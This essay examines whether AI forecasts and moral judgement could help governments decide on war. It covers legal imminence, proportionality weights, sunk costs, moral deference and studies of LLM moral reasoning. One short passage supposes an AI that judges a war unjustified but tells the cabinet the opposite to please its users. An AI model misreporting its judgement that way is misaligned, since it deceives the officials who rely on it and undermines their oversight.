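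Roscini's view of imminence would strictly limit when an AI's forecast could help justify a first strike. He argues that even if the law permits such a strike, the attack it is meant to stop must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. He also argues that preventive force has no legal basis. On this reading, a 95 percent chance of an attack in three years' time would not make a first strike lawful, however reliable the forecast.

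Katie Johnston thinks AI changes very little. In her article in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), she accepts that lawyers must consider what imminence means when states use AI, as they do with any new weapons technology. But she argues that the law on resort to force is not concerned with how or why a state reached its decision. A use of force counts as an armed attack because of its scale and effects, whether a person or a machine started it and whether or not they made a mistake.

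Johnston asks whether AI changes the legal test, while Deeks and colleagues are mainly concerned with how well a state can apply it. Both could be right, because the law might stay the same while AI makes states better or worse at judging whether they have met its conditions. The law is less settled on force that nobody intended. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, examines whether a state breaks the Charter's ban if, for example, its drone misidentifies a face and kills a civilian in another country.

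A government that deliberately starts a war because its AI wrongly predicted that a neighbour would invade has no such excuse. Deeks and colleagues argue that a state is responsible for what its algorithms do, just as it is for what its officials do. If Johnston is also right, the neighbour has suffered an armed attack and may defend itself, even if the forecast was the best possible.

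## Would better forecasts settle whether a war is proportionate?

A country can have a just cause and still be wrong to go to war if the war would do too much harm. When the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, NATO had a just cause for defending the country. But most people think defending it would have been horribly wrong, because that might have started a global nuclear war. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), uses this case to show how much a war's justification depends on its consequences.

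### Which goods and harms count?

Hurka rejects the simplest rule, adding up everything good and bad that a war would bring about, because some goods can't justify killing. The Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s, but no economic recovery could make an otherwise disproportionate war permissible. Nor could faster scientific progress, or the satisfaction of soldiers who are tired of training and want to fight.

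In judging whether a war is proportionate, Hurka counts only the benefits that belong to its just causes. Some causes, such as resisting an invasion or stopping a genocide, are enough to justify war by themselves. Others, such as disarming an aggressor or deterring future ones, count only if the country also has a sufficient cause. For example, he thinks Iraq's weapons did not justify Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor. But after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, disarming Iraq became a legitimate aim and counted in the war's favour.

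How a war produces a good also matters. For a while, the Gulf War of 1991 seemed likely to help settle the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians, because it had brought Western and Arab states into one coalition. Hurka would not have counted a settlement in the war's favour, since it would have come from building the coalition and not from freeing Kuwait. An AI might have accurately forecast whether the war would help bring about a settlement, but a government would still have had to decide whether to count it.

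Hurka sets no such limit on harms, so he counts economic damage against a war even though he doesn't count economic gains in its favour. McMahan disagrees in *Proportionality and Just Cause* (2014). He argues that if a war makes some people poorer, much larger economic gains for others can offset their losses, though he accepts that some goods can't offset some harms.

Oberman (2017), in *War and poverty*, would sometimes count against a war the good that the government could have done with the money. Suppose a war costs $10 billion and aid could save a life for every $10,000. The money could then have saved a million lives, far more than most wars kill in battle. Hurka would leave these lives out. He doesn't think the Gulf War was disproportionate merely because its budget would have done more good as aid to Africa.

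Fear may count as well. *Proportionality, Psychic Harm, and the Day After*, a guest post on Daily Nous about the war in Gaza, supposes that the war kills about 30,000 people and saves a few thousand. The post calls this grossly disproportionate if only deaths count, but argues that the terror of living under the threat of another attack should count too and could change the verdict. It adds that the psychological harm to Gazans must also count.

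Another dispute is about harms that depend on somebody else's wrongdoing. Critics said the sanctions on Iraq after 1991 had killed 500,000 children. Defenders replied that Saddam Hussein could have prevented many of the deaths by making fuller use of a UN programme that let Iraq sell oil for food. Hurka concludes that the sanctions may have been entirely unobjectionable or grossly disproportionate, depending on how far Saddam's choices reduce the responsibility of the states that imposed them. He leaves that question open, rejecting only the extreme view that the wrongdoer bears all the blame, because that view would have allowed NATO to risk nuclear war over Czechoslovakia.

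New weapons raise the same problem. Heather Roff used Hurka's account to argue that even a defensive war is disproportionate if a state plans to fight it with fully autonomous weapons, because the weapons would embitter the enemy and start an arms race. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips 2021) replies that any imbalance of power causes resentment, and that governments would still have to treat war as a last resort. A good forecaster could help with much of this disagreement. But someone would have to decide how much of the blame for an arms race belongs to a country that was only defending itself, and Hurka doubts that such distant harms count heavily against it.

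### One forecast, several verdicts

Suppose a country of 10 million people faces an invasion, and everyone accepts an AI's forecast of what will happen if it fights. Its army will kill 10,000 foreign civilians as a side effect of attacking military targets, and 15,000 of its own soldiers, all volunteers, will die. Fighting will save 12,000 of its civilians and preserve its independence. Leaving the invading soldiers aside for now, the goods outweigh the harms if

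12,000 + I > (k × 10,000) + (v × 15,000)

Here, *I* is the number of lives that independence is worth, *k* is how much worse it is to kill someone than to fail to save someone, and *v* is how much a volunteer's death counts compared with a civilian's. The AI can estimate the three numbers of deaths, but *I*, *k* and *v* are moral weights.

| How the deaths count | Harms | Lives saved | Verdict without independence | Independence must be worth |
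|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 25,000 | 12,000 | Fails | More than 13,000 lives |
| Volunteers left out | 10,000 | 12,000 | Passes | Nothing |
| Volunteers left out, killing counts three times as much | 30,000 | 12,000 | Fails | More than 18,000 lives |

If independence is worth 20,000 lives, the war is proportionate in all three rows. If independence is worth nothing, the war is proportionate only in the second row, and narrowly. In that case, if killing and failing to save are weighted equally, the war is proportionate only when a volunteer's death counts for less than 13 percent of a civilian's. If volunteers' deaths are not counted, killing must be less than 1.2 times as bad as failing to save.

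People also disagree about how much harm is excessive. Hurka cites another philosopher, Douglas Lackey, who thinks a war for a just cause is proportionate unless it does "a great deal more harm than good". If "a great deal more" means three times as much, the limit is 36,000 deaths, and the war is proportionate in every row even if independence is worth nothing.

### Whose deaths count for less?

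Volunteers' deaths might be discounted because they agreed to take the risk, and Hurka accepts this argument up to a point. When an army must risk either its own soldiers or enemy civilians, he gives their lives about equal weight, because the soldiers count for more as fellow citizens but for less because they accepted the danger. McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, thinks that harms to soldiers may count for somewhat less than harms to civilians because soldiers have a duty to accept risks.

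Neither argument supports leaving volunteers out altogether. If their deaths counted for nothing, a defence in which a million of them died would be no worse than one in which ten died. *Proportionality and combat trauma* (2024) argues that harms to a country's own soldiers must count, including the psychological harm of having to kill. The second row of the table is therefore the hardest to defend, although it is the only one in which the war is proportionate even if independence is given no weight.

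Hurka's later essay *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) gives more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to the benefits it produces. McMahan shows how much the relative weight can vary. He imagines a woman who can save herself from a murderer only by doing something that will also kill innocent bystanders. Some philosophers think she may favour her own life and kill one or perhaps two of them. If soldiers may do the same on her behalf, and may also favour their fellow citizens, they might be allowed to kill three foreign civilians for each civilian they save.

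McMahan himself thinks she may not kill even one bystander. To find a limit, he uses the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people would divert it, but he suspects that fewer would to save only three or four. Many people also think it is worse to create a new danger, as a bomb does, than to divert an existing one. He concludes that these intuitions seem to require saving at least six civilians for each one killed. The intuitions are weak evidence for an exact number, but they do show that the permissive ratio needs a defence.

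In the example, saving 12,000 civilians would justify killing up to 36,000 foreign civilians on the permissive ratio and only 2,000 on the restrictive one. The forecast is 10,000 deaths, so the war is proportionate on the permissive ratio but not on the restrictive one. Correcting the forecast would change the permissive verdict only if it were more than three times too low, and the restrictive verdict only if it were at least five times too high. McMahan is writing about acts within a war, but he thinks that when a war's only aim is to protect civilians, the best way to judge those acts is generally to judge the whole war.

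The invading soldiers' deaths raise a different problem, because theorists disagree about how much those deaths count. Just war theorists traditionally left all combatants' deaths out of the calculation. Hurka comes close to this, since he thinks an army at war may kill virtually any number of enemy soldiers to save one of its own, although he sets aside the case of innocent conscripts. McMahan argues that soldiers who fight for an unjust side are usually liable to attack, meaning they have lost their right not to be attacked because they are responsible for a wrongful threat. But their liability has limits, so it might be proportionate to capture, but not to kill, a blameless conscript who will contribute almost nothing to the invasion.

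McMahan calls this test narrow proportionality. Wide proportionality, which is much stricter, is the test for harm to people who are not liable to it, such as bystanders. In the second row of the table, the war passes by a margin of only 2,000 lives. It would fail if the defenders would also kill 3,000 conscripts who were not liable to be killed and whose deaths counted fully. An AI might estimate how many of the invaders were conscripts and what each unit would do, but it could not infer from those estimates how far fear or ignorance excuses the conscripts.

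Independence is the hardest item to weigh. Hurka argues that three features of an invasion together justify killing, even if none would alone: it takes political rights from a great many people, it comes with a threat to kill anyone who resists, and it violates what people regard as their home. But he can't say exactly how much killing they justify, because he knows of no deeper value by which to compare self-government with death.

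In the example, 18,000 lives is one for every 556 citizens. If each death costs 40 years of life, independence would have to be worth about 26 days of life to each citizen. Many people would gladly give that up to keep their country independent. But not everyone accepts that small losses to millions can add up to a reason to kill. Hurka thinks it would be wrong for even a million people to kill to avoid being tickled. He thinks losing independence is serious enough to add up, but is unsure whether this holds for small or undemocratic countries.

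### Do past losses count?

The weights can also change the verdict on a war that has already begun. Suppose a government judges at the start that victory would justify killing up to 10,000 foreign civilians. A year later, its army has killed 10,000 but has not won. The AI now forecasts that one more offensive would win the war and kill another 2,000.

Uzan (2020), in *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*, describes four camps in this debate. They differ in what share of the past deaths they subtract from the original limit:

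| Camp | Share subtracted | Further deaths allowed | Launch the offensive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 100% | 0 | No |
| Discount | Some, e.g. 50% | 5,000 | Yes |
| Prospect | None | 10,000 | Yes |
| Addition | Less than none, e.g. −50% | 15,000 | Yes |

McMahan, in *Proportionality and Time*, argues that proportionality should be judged only by future harms and benefits, with a possible exception for past losses that victory could partly redeem. Fabre (2014), in *War Exit*, separates the ethics of ending a war from the ethics of starting it, and points out that a state that was right to start a war might later have a duty to seek peace.

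A government that weighs only future harms and benefits can keep approving one more offensive. According to an article from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, ignoring the harm already done would let governments continue a failing war almost without limit, especially because professional soldiers tend to believe that one more push will succeed. In *The War Trap* (2015), David Rodin discusses the resulting dilemma, in which each step can be justified when it is taken although the war as a whole is not.

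Better forecasts would help a great deal. Suppose victory justifies 10,000 deaths, and each offensive kills 4,000 people and has a 50 percent chance of winning. An offensive is worth 5,000 deaths on average, so the government should launch it, and another if it fails. On average it will need two offensives, which will kill 8,000 people, so the plan is proportionate from the start. In one case out of eight, the first three offensives will all fail and kill 12,000 people, but that would be bad luck rather than bad reasoning. Now suppose the generals say the chance is 50 percent when it is really 20. The government will need five offensives on average, which will kill 20,000 people. An AI that gave the true figure would show that each offensive is worth only 2,000 deaths, so the government should not launch even the first.

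Accurate forecasts therefore make it much less dangerous to ignore past losses, but they do not refute the Quota view. Someone who thinks victory could never justify more than 10,000 deaths can accept all these probabilities and still insist on stopping.

### How much do experts disagree?

If experts agreed on the weights, an AI could use theirs. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested how reliably people judge whether a single attack is proportionate when an army expects to kill civilians as a side effect of hitting a legitimate military target. They questioned legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two countries, and laypeople. They examined whether the members of each group agreed with one another and responded to relevant factors, and how well they resisted biases.

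Experts and officers, unlike laypeople, responded well to the relevant factors, but the experts did not reach reasonable agreement on how many civilians an army may kill. Both findings can be true because people can respond to the same factors but set different limits. One expert might accept 5 civilian deaths to destroy a minor target and 10 to destroy a major one, while another might accept 50 and 100. Both double their limit for the major target, but the second expert's limits are ten times higher. If an AI corrected their beliefs about the target, both would change their answers but still disagree.

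An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, also found that relevant facts affected how 331 lawyers and legal academics judged targeted killings. So there is decent evidence that better facts would change experts' verdicts, but much less reason to expect that the experts would then agree.

Experts might disagree even more about whole wars than about single attacks, because they would also have to weigh independence, deterrence and the deaths of several groups of soldiers. But the law on single attacks compares civilian deaths with "military advantage", and Hurka and McMahan both object that the value of such an advantage depends on what the war is for. Some of the disagreement about attacks may arise because the comparison leaves out the war's aims, and experts who knew those aims might agree more. The experiment gives good reason to expect experts to disagree about wars, but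 they could disagree considerably more or less than they did about attacks.

### When would a forecast decide the matter?

An extreme enough forecast can settle the question despite most of these disagreements. Suppose the cabinet in the example fears that the invader's ally will use nuclear weapons. A 5 percent chance of 20 million deaths adds a million expected deaths. The war is then disproportionate in every row of the table, even if independence is worth 20,000 lives. Only someone who blamed the enemy for all the nuclear deaths, or put an enormous value on independence, would still approve of it.

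Then a better analyst establishes that the ally has no usable nuclear weapons and that the invading army is close to mutiny. The revised forecast is that the defenders will kill 500 foreign civilians and lose 1,000 volunteers, while still saving 12,000 civilians. The three ways of counting now give harms of 1,500, 500 and 1,500, so the war counts as proportionate under all three, and even under McMahan's restrictive ratio, which allows 2,000 foreign civilian deaths. People who disagree about all the weights should therefore all change their minds because of the new forecast.

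Hurka similarly says that people can sometimes judge proportionality without exact measurements. He thinks a conventional war to defend a country's sovereignty is normally proportionate, while a tactic that kills many enemy civilians to spare a few soldiers is not. He also distinguishes a war's actual effects from those that were likely given the evidence, so a war can be proportionate by one standard and disproportionate by the other. Better forecasts bring the likely effects closer to the actual ones, however those effects are weighed.

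The forecasts that would most clearly settle whether a war is proportionate are often about small chances of catastrophe, which are the hardest to check. The risk of catastrophe can also change what a country may fight for. McMahan argues in *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War* that the danger of nuclear escalation may make it impermissible for Ukraine to achieve all of its just goals.

### What would count as success?

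The chance of success depends on the aim, and Renic lists three that Ukraine might have: retaking Crimea, recovering all the territory Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. After Ukraine's successful counteroffensive in 2022, General Milley encouraged its leaders to seek a political settlement on favourable terms. Someone could agree with him about the military odds and still reject his advice because they think Ukraine should not settle for less than all its territory.

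Renic argues that success in war has no universal scale. It varies so much between wars, and even between stages of the same war, that an AI may learn little from comparing them. He adds that AI can analyse the size of an army or an economy much more easily than morale, will and luck. He also thinks a government should measure success against a just peace, which is a moral and political idea.

Renic's best example is NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya. The military outcome was never in doubt, and he thinks an AI would only have confirmed that victory would be quick. That forecast would have been accurate but of little use, because it would not have covered the political collapse that followed or the slave markets that later appeared in the country.

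This is a good argument against asking only who will win the fighting, but a weaker one against using AI. NATO could have asked how likely Libya was to have a working government five years later, and a good forecaster might have given a discouraging answer. An AI could also give a separate probability for each of Ukraine's aims, such as 85 percent for survival, 25 percent for recovering the land lost since 2022 and 5 percent for retaking Crimea (these figures are invented). Separate probabilities would show that Ukraine had a choice of aims, though not which one it should choose. Each aim also needs its own test of proportionality. If Ukraine's survival were already secure and retaking Crimea would kill another 8,000 civilians, the value of survival could not justify those deaths.

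Most of Renic's other points apply equally to human analysts. A general who says that victory is "likely" has also had to guess at the enemy's morale, usually without showing how. The role of luck in war is a reason to use probabilities. Renic's example of misplaced faith in numbers is the Vietnam War, in which American officials relied on irrelevant and often inaccurate statistics, treated the number of enemy dead as a measure of progress and underestimated how long North Vietnam would keep fighting. Their mistake was to aim at what they could count, and they made it without modern AI.

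Renic's argument that AI would change how leaders think is stronger. He accepts that humans have a dismal record of judging wars, and that a system free of revenge and groupthink might correct some of their errors. But he fears that leaders who rely on AI will come to see war as an engineering problem and stop asking what a just peace is or what losses are acceptable to achieve it. In his view, optimising a decision also makes it brittle, like the supply chains that failed during the COVID-19 pandemic because companies had removed all the slack. He wants governments to keep time for political, legal and moral argument, even though this is inefficient.

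A spreadsheet could have the same effect, but an AI seems more likely to, because it answers quickly and fluently on almost any subject and people tend to accept computers' answers. But Renic does not test this prediction about how officials will behave. Researchers could give two groups of officials the same crisis, let only one group consult an AI, and compare how long each group spends discussing what the war would be for.

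## Does skill at analysis carry over to moral judgement?

Even with perfect forecasts, somebody has to judge how much worse a mistaken war is than a failure to defend, and how many foreign civilians an army may kill to save one of its own. A cabinet could also hand those judgements to an AI, and would have good reason to if being better than human experts at analysis also made the AI a better moral judge.

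### Which moral mistakes could better reasoning correct?

Many moral mistakes begin as factual ones. People who opposed votes for women often claimed that women couldn't understand politics, and anyone who gave up that claim lost much of their argument. Governments have convinced themselves to go to war by expecting quick victories and grateful crowds. An adviser that got the facts right would avoid mistakes of this kind.

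A good reasoner should also notice when judgements conflict. Suppose a minister once condemned a rival's surprise attack on a reactor as aggression, and now defends an ally's attack on another reactor as self-defence. An AI could point out that the evidence, the warning and the death toll were the same. But this would not tell her which judgement to give up, because she could become consistent by condemning both attacks or by excusing both.

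*Limitations of Computational Morality* cites the philosopher Peter Singer's view that moral expertise involves gathering information, assessing its relevance, combining it with a basic moral position and eliminating bias. An AI that excels at analysis would be better at gathering information and might well be less biased, but it would still need a basic moral position, which the other skills don't provide.

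Leaders also have their own interests. A war can keep a failing prime minister in office, and the people who order a war seldom fight in it. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) asks whether language models could be more impartial because they lack these interests. The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own class, race, sex or talents. Critics reply that people can't forget who they are. A model has no class or nationality to forget, and has learned from text about many kinds of people. Neuman calls this possible standpoint a "view from everywhere".

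Neuman presents this as a research programme and suggests four explanations for a model that sounds impartial. It might really reason as Rawls wanted. It might be averaging the opinions in its training text, or repeating the outlook of the educated, English-speaking institutions that wrote much of it. Or its developers might have rewarded it for using the language of fairness. Pooled forecasts did well in the 2022 forecasting contest because individual errors partly cancel out, but averaging opinions won't cancel a prejudice that most writers share. People killed in a war also can't write afterwards about whether it was worth fighting, and, as Neuman points out, affluent, literate people produce more of the text.

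Completely impartial people could still disagree about a war because they hold different principles. The economist John Harsanyi showed that someone who has an equal chance of being anyone, and who maximises expected welfare, will choose as a utilitarian would. Rawls gives priority to the worst off. Suppose a war would free 10 million people from a harsh occupier but kill 8,000 of them. Harsanyi's chooser would face a 0.08 percent chance of death and might gladly accept it for a near-certain gain in freedom. Someone who also didn't know who they would be, but who applied Rawls's priority to the war, would consider the 8,000 first and might refuse.

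### Would a superintelligence be more likely to be right?

Nick Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". He meant that it would answer moral questions more accurately if they have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach. He later proposed the principle of epistemic deference, under which humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours (Pablo, *Principle of epistemic deference*, EA Forum encyclopedia entry, 2022).

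This principle helps the cabinet less than it seems to. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom" and social skills. Such a machine would presumably judge wars well, but only because the definition already includes that skill. A system that is superb at forecasting and ordinary at everything else isn't a superintelligence, so the principle doesn't help decide whether to trust its moral verdicts.

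Bostrom also suggests that people who are unsure how to evaluate an outcome could ask such a machine to estimate how they would have evaluated it after thinking carefully for a very long time. That turns a moral question into a prediction about people, which is closer to what a good analyst does. But nobody could check the prediction, and a pacifist and a general might still disagree after all that thought.

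### Why is a moral judge harder to train than a forecaster?

Developers can use later events to correct an AI's forecasts. If it gives a 70 percent chance to each of 100 attacks and only 40 take place, they can train it to be less confident. They can't correct its judgements about whether wars are justified in this way, because no later event shows which of those judgements were wrong.

Developers have to train moral answers on something else, usually human judgement. In MedEthEx, an early system, a medical ethicist rated how strongly each of four duties applied to a case and said which response was right, and the program worked out a rule that fitted her answers. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) points out that the program could only approximate the ethicist who trained it, and couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Today's language models learn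 from the ratings of many people, which avoids this technical problem but doesn't settle who is right. If nine raters in ten think that foreigners' deaths hardly matter, training on their approval will teach the model to agree, and a more capable model would learn the same mistake more thoroughly.

An AI can become very good at mathematics with the help of step-by-step proof checks, which don't require waiting for events. Moral arguments also have steps, and a good reasoner can find contradictions and hidden assumptions in them. So the lack of outcomes to check moral judgements against doesn't show that an AI can't improve at ethics. But mathematicians nearly always come to agree on whether a proof is valid. Two philosophers can agree that every step of an argument about killing bystanders follows and still reach opposite conclusions because one rejects a premise.

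Professional philosophers also provide the closest thing to a test of whether people's skill at analysis carries over to moral judgement, and the results are not encouraging. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral puzzles in different orders, and reported that the order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. In a second study in 2015, they made some participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case. Neither this nor expertise on those particular puzzles reduced the effect.

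These experiments show that years of training in moral argument don't protect people from one obvious distraction, but not that the training is useless. In Statman and his colleagues' experiment on civilian deaths, experts responded to the relevant factors better than laypeople did, although they disagreed about the limits. An AI reasons differently from people and might not share this weakness, but the tests described below suggest that several models do.

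### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He gave an early version in a 2003 essay, where he imagined a superintelligence whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. More intelligence would make it better at producing paperclips, but wouldn't give it any reason to want something else.

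Petersen (2016) is more hopeful in *Superintelligence as superethical*. He argues that a superintelligence with complex goals would have to learn them, and so would have to reason about what they should be. It would also see no sharp line between its own goals and those of others, which might make its reasoning ethical. This could happen, but it depends on how the machine learns its goals, and an AI that forecasts wars need not learn its goals by reasoning about what they should be.

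The orthogonality thesis is about a machine's goals, not its knowledge. It therefore doesn't show that an intelligent machine would be a poor moral judge, although people sometimes use it to argue this. A skilled con man may understand honesty very well. Similarly, an AI might judge correctly that a war is unjustified but tell the cabinet the opposite, because it learned in training to please its users. A government therefore has to ask whether the system judges well and, separately, whether it will report its judgement honestly.

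### What if there are no moral truths?

Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Others, such as the philosopher J. L. Mackie, deny that values are "part of the fabric of the world". The arguments about carry-over prove different things on the two views:

| Argument | If there are moral truths | If there are none |
|---|---|---|
| Better facts remove many moral mistakes | The AI gets closer to the truth if its basic values are roughly right | Its verdicts fit more exactly the values it starts with |
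| Better reasoners are more consistent | The AI holds fewer conflicting beliefs, but may be consistently wrong | It can help people act coherently on their own values |
| A superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true | People should defer, if reasoning can reach moral truths | The argument covers only facts, including what people would value after reflection |
| No event scores a moral verdict | The AI may have found the truth, but no outcome can confirm it | There is no correct verdict to score against, only people's standards |
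| Intelligence is compatible with many goals | An AI might know what is right and not act on it | Its goals may be terrible for people, but they can't be mistaken |
| Philosophers show order effects | Their training hasn't made them reliable on these puzzles | Their verdicts don't reflect stable values |

If there are moral truths, an AI could judge whether a war is justified much better than any human, but a cabinet would struggle to recognise that it did. If there are none, "better" has to mean better by somebody's standards. The AI could then help the cabinet apply its own values, but however intelligent it was, it could not prove to a pacifist that those are the values to apply.

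### Should a government accept a verdict that it doesn't understand?

Moral deference means accepting a moral verdict because a trusted source gives it, rather than because one sees the reasons for it. The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. A friend she knows to be reliable tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes this without further thought. Most people find this odd, though they would not find it odd if she trusted the same friend about the weather.

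The philosopher Sarah McGrath thinks this difference needs explaining. The oddity is greatest in what *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* calls pure moral deference, where the person already knows every relevant non-moral fact the adviser knows. Hills explains it by saying that Eleanor lacks understanding. Eleanor may now have a true belief, but she can't say why eating meat is wrong or work out what that implies about leather shoes. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, quotes Hills's claim that ordinary adults have "strong reasons" against relying on other people's word in moral matters, even an expert's, though Hills allows for exceptions.

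Enoch (2014) argues in *A Defense Of Moral Deference* that deferring to someone else's moral judgement is sometimes a duty because, other things being equal, people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Suppose a minister thinks she has a 60 percent chance of judging a war correctly and an adviser has an 80 percent chance. If she follows her own judgement, her risk of doing wrong is 40 percent instead of 20 percent, and other people bear the added risk. Enoch thinks deference still seems "fishy" because we want people to respond to what makes an act wrong. We would rather a general spared a village out of concern for its people than because a machine had told him it was right.

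These positions are less opposed than they look. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, accepts that it may almost always be right to defer when finding out for oneself would be burdensome, but thinks it would still have been better to reach the answer without deferring. Knutzen proposes a presumption against deference that strong reasons can override. He adds that it is usually worse to keep a moral belief for years on somebody's word than to adopt it that way. A student who accepts a professor's conclusion can think it through later, but something has gone wrong if he still has no reason of his own after twenty years.

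Enoch's argument is strong for the cabinet with a neighbour's army at its border. If the war is wrong, the people it kills will gain nothing from ministers having thought for themselves, so it would be hard for ministers to refuse an adviser that really was right more often than they were.

Enoch's minister needs some reason to believe the 80 percent figure, and no record of outcomes can give her one. She could test the AI on past wars that she supported and later regretted. But a language model has been trained on what historians wrote afterwards, so this test has the same leakage problem as testing forecasts on old questions. An AI that condemns the 2003 invasion of Iraq today may only be repeating judgements made in hindsight.

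Understanding why a war is justified also has a practical use that understanding lacks in Eleanor's case. Suppose the AI approves a war because it will save 12,000 civilians from an advancing army, and six months later that army retreats. Ministers who understood the reason will see that it no longer applies, but those who know only that the war is "justified" may go on fighting. They will also have trouble explaining the war to their soldiers, to parliament and to the people they are bombing. Fileva, in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, contrasts being told that it is raining with being told that some war is unjust.

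Knutzen thinks deference is called for only when a decision is urgent, since otherwise people can suspend judgement and think. This suggests a reasonable policy for war. A government under missile attack might have to trust an AI whose reasoning it can't follow, but one planning a preventive war against a threat ten years away has time to think for itself. A government that defers on the first night of a war should not still be citing the AI's judgement as its reason a year later.

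Most deference to an AI about war would be on both factual and moral questions. If the AI's verdict is that a war would be wrong, ministers can't tell whether that is because it forecasts more deaths than the generals do or because it gives more weight to the same deaths. They have good reason to trust a proven forecaster about the number of deaths, but much less reason to trust it about how much weight those deaths deserve, so they should ask for the forecast and the weighting separately.

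### People rate AI moral advice highly

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations above those written by people. This is limited evidence of moral skill, because those people were university students, who did not set a high standard.

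*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from his New York Times column, The Ethicist. The 900 people who rated the advice found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

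As the word "perceived" in the title indicates, these 900 people reported which advice seemed correct to them, with no answer key to check against. If researchers had asked the public in the summer of 1914 to rate advice on going to war, eloquent advice to fight might well have received the highest ratings in several countries. A forecaster whose prediction sounded unconvincing gets credit if it turns out to be right, but moral advice that is rated low because it goes against its readers' convictions has no such later test.

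Raters may also respond to how the advice is written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the models' higher ratings to style. Clear and considerate advice is still worth having, but an AI that writes well would be just as persuasive to a cabinet when its advice was wrong.

### Can models weigh considerations as well as list them?

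Julia Haas and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, writing in *Nature* in 2026, distinguished moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the right reasons. They warned that a model could imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls a "facsimile problem".

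Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the pessimism has gone too far. They re-examined MoReBench, a test in which philosophers wrote a checklist of what a good analysis of each dilemma should include. Strong models had met only about 60 to 75 percent of these criteria when they wrote freely about a dilemma. Zhu and Lazar instead gave the models the philosophers' own task of writing the checklist, and measured how much of the human version they covered on 100 dilemmas:

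| Model | Share covered by its own checklist | Share covered by its free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

They also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than the test's rules allowed. After two AI models rewrote these criteria, the average score for free answers on all 500 dilemmas rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

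This is good evidence that models know which considerations matter. It is less clear that they weigh them well, because an answer can mention every consideration and still give one absurd weight. Broader criteria are also easier to meet, and an AI model decided whether each answer met them. No human wrote open-ended answers for comparison, so Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that nobody can say whether a score of 60 percent is better or worse than a person's.

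The results don't support the idea that moral judgement rises in step with analytic skill. The last four models in the table are tiny and far weaker at analysis than the first three, yet they list moral considerations almost as well. They do worse when they have to write an analysis, but on the full set, Gemma 3 4B, another very small model, scored 69.7 for its free answers, close to GPT-5.4's 70.2. Either models acquire this kind of moral knowledge long before they become good analysts, or the test doesn't separate good moral judges from mediocre ones.

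In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested directly how models weigh moral values, with less favourable results. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description showed a breach of one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and the researchers used six sets of descriptions, from the most severe to the mildest, each in two orders, which gave 60 complete sets of answers across the five models.

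A judge who weighs wrongs should be able to rank them. If betraying a friend is worse than insulting a priest, and insulting a priest is worse than cheating at cards, then betraying a friend must be worse than cheating at cards. The model's answers fitted some ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, whereas random answers to 21 such pairs would do so only about once in 416 tries. But the model gave at least 90 percent probability to every choice its ranking implied in only 8 sets.

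Wasson and colleagues then compared the two orders and found that swapping which description came first changed the ranking, or how the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and as the second least bad in the other. This also casts some doubt on the 36 successes, because a model that always chose the first description could produce a perfect ranking without weighing anything if the pairs followed a fixed order.

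The figure of 26 out of 30 sounds worse than it is, because a single swap between two nearly equal wrongs counts as a change. GPT-5.2 did much better than the others, giving the same result in both orders for three of its six sets. The researchers also ran every model with reasoning switched off and read its choice from the first word it would produce. A cabinet using an AI adviser would surely let it reason first, and nobody has repeated this test with reasoning switched on.

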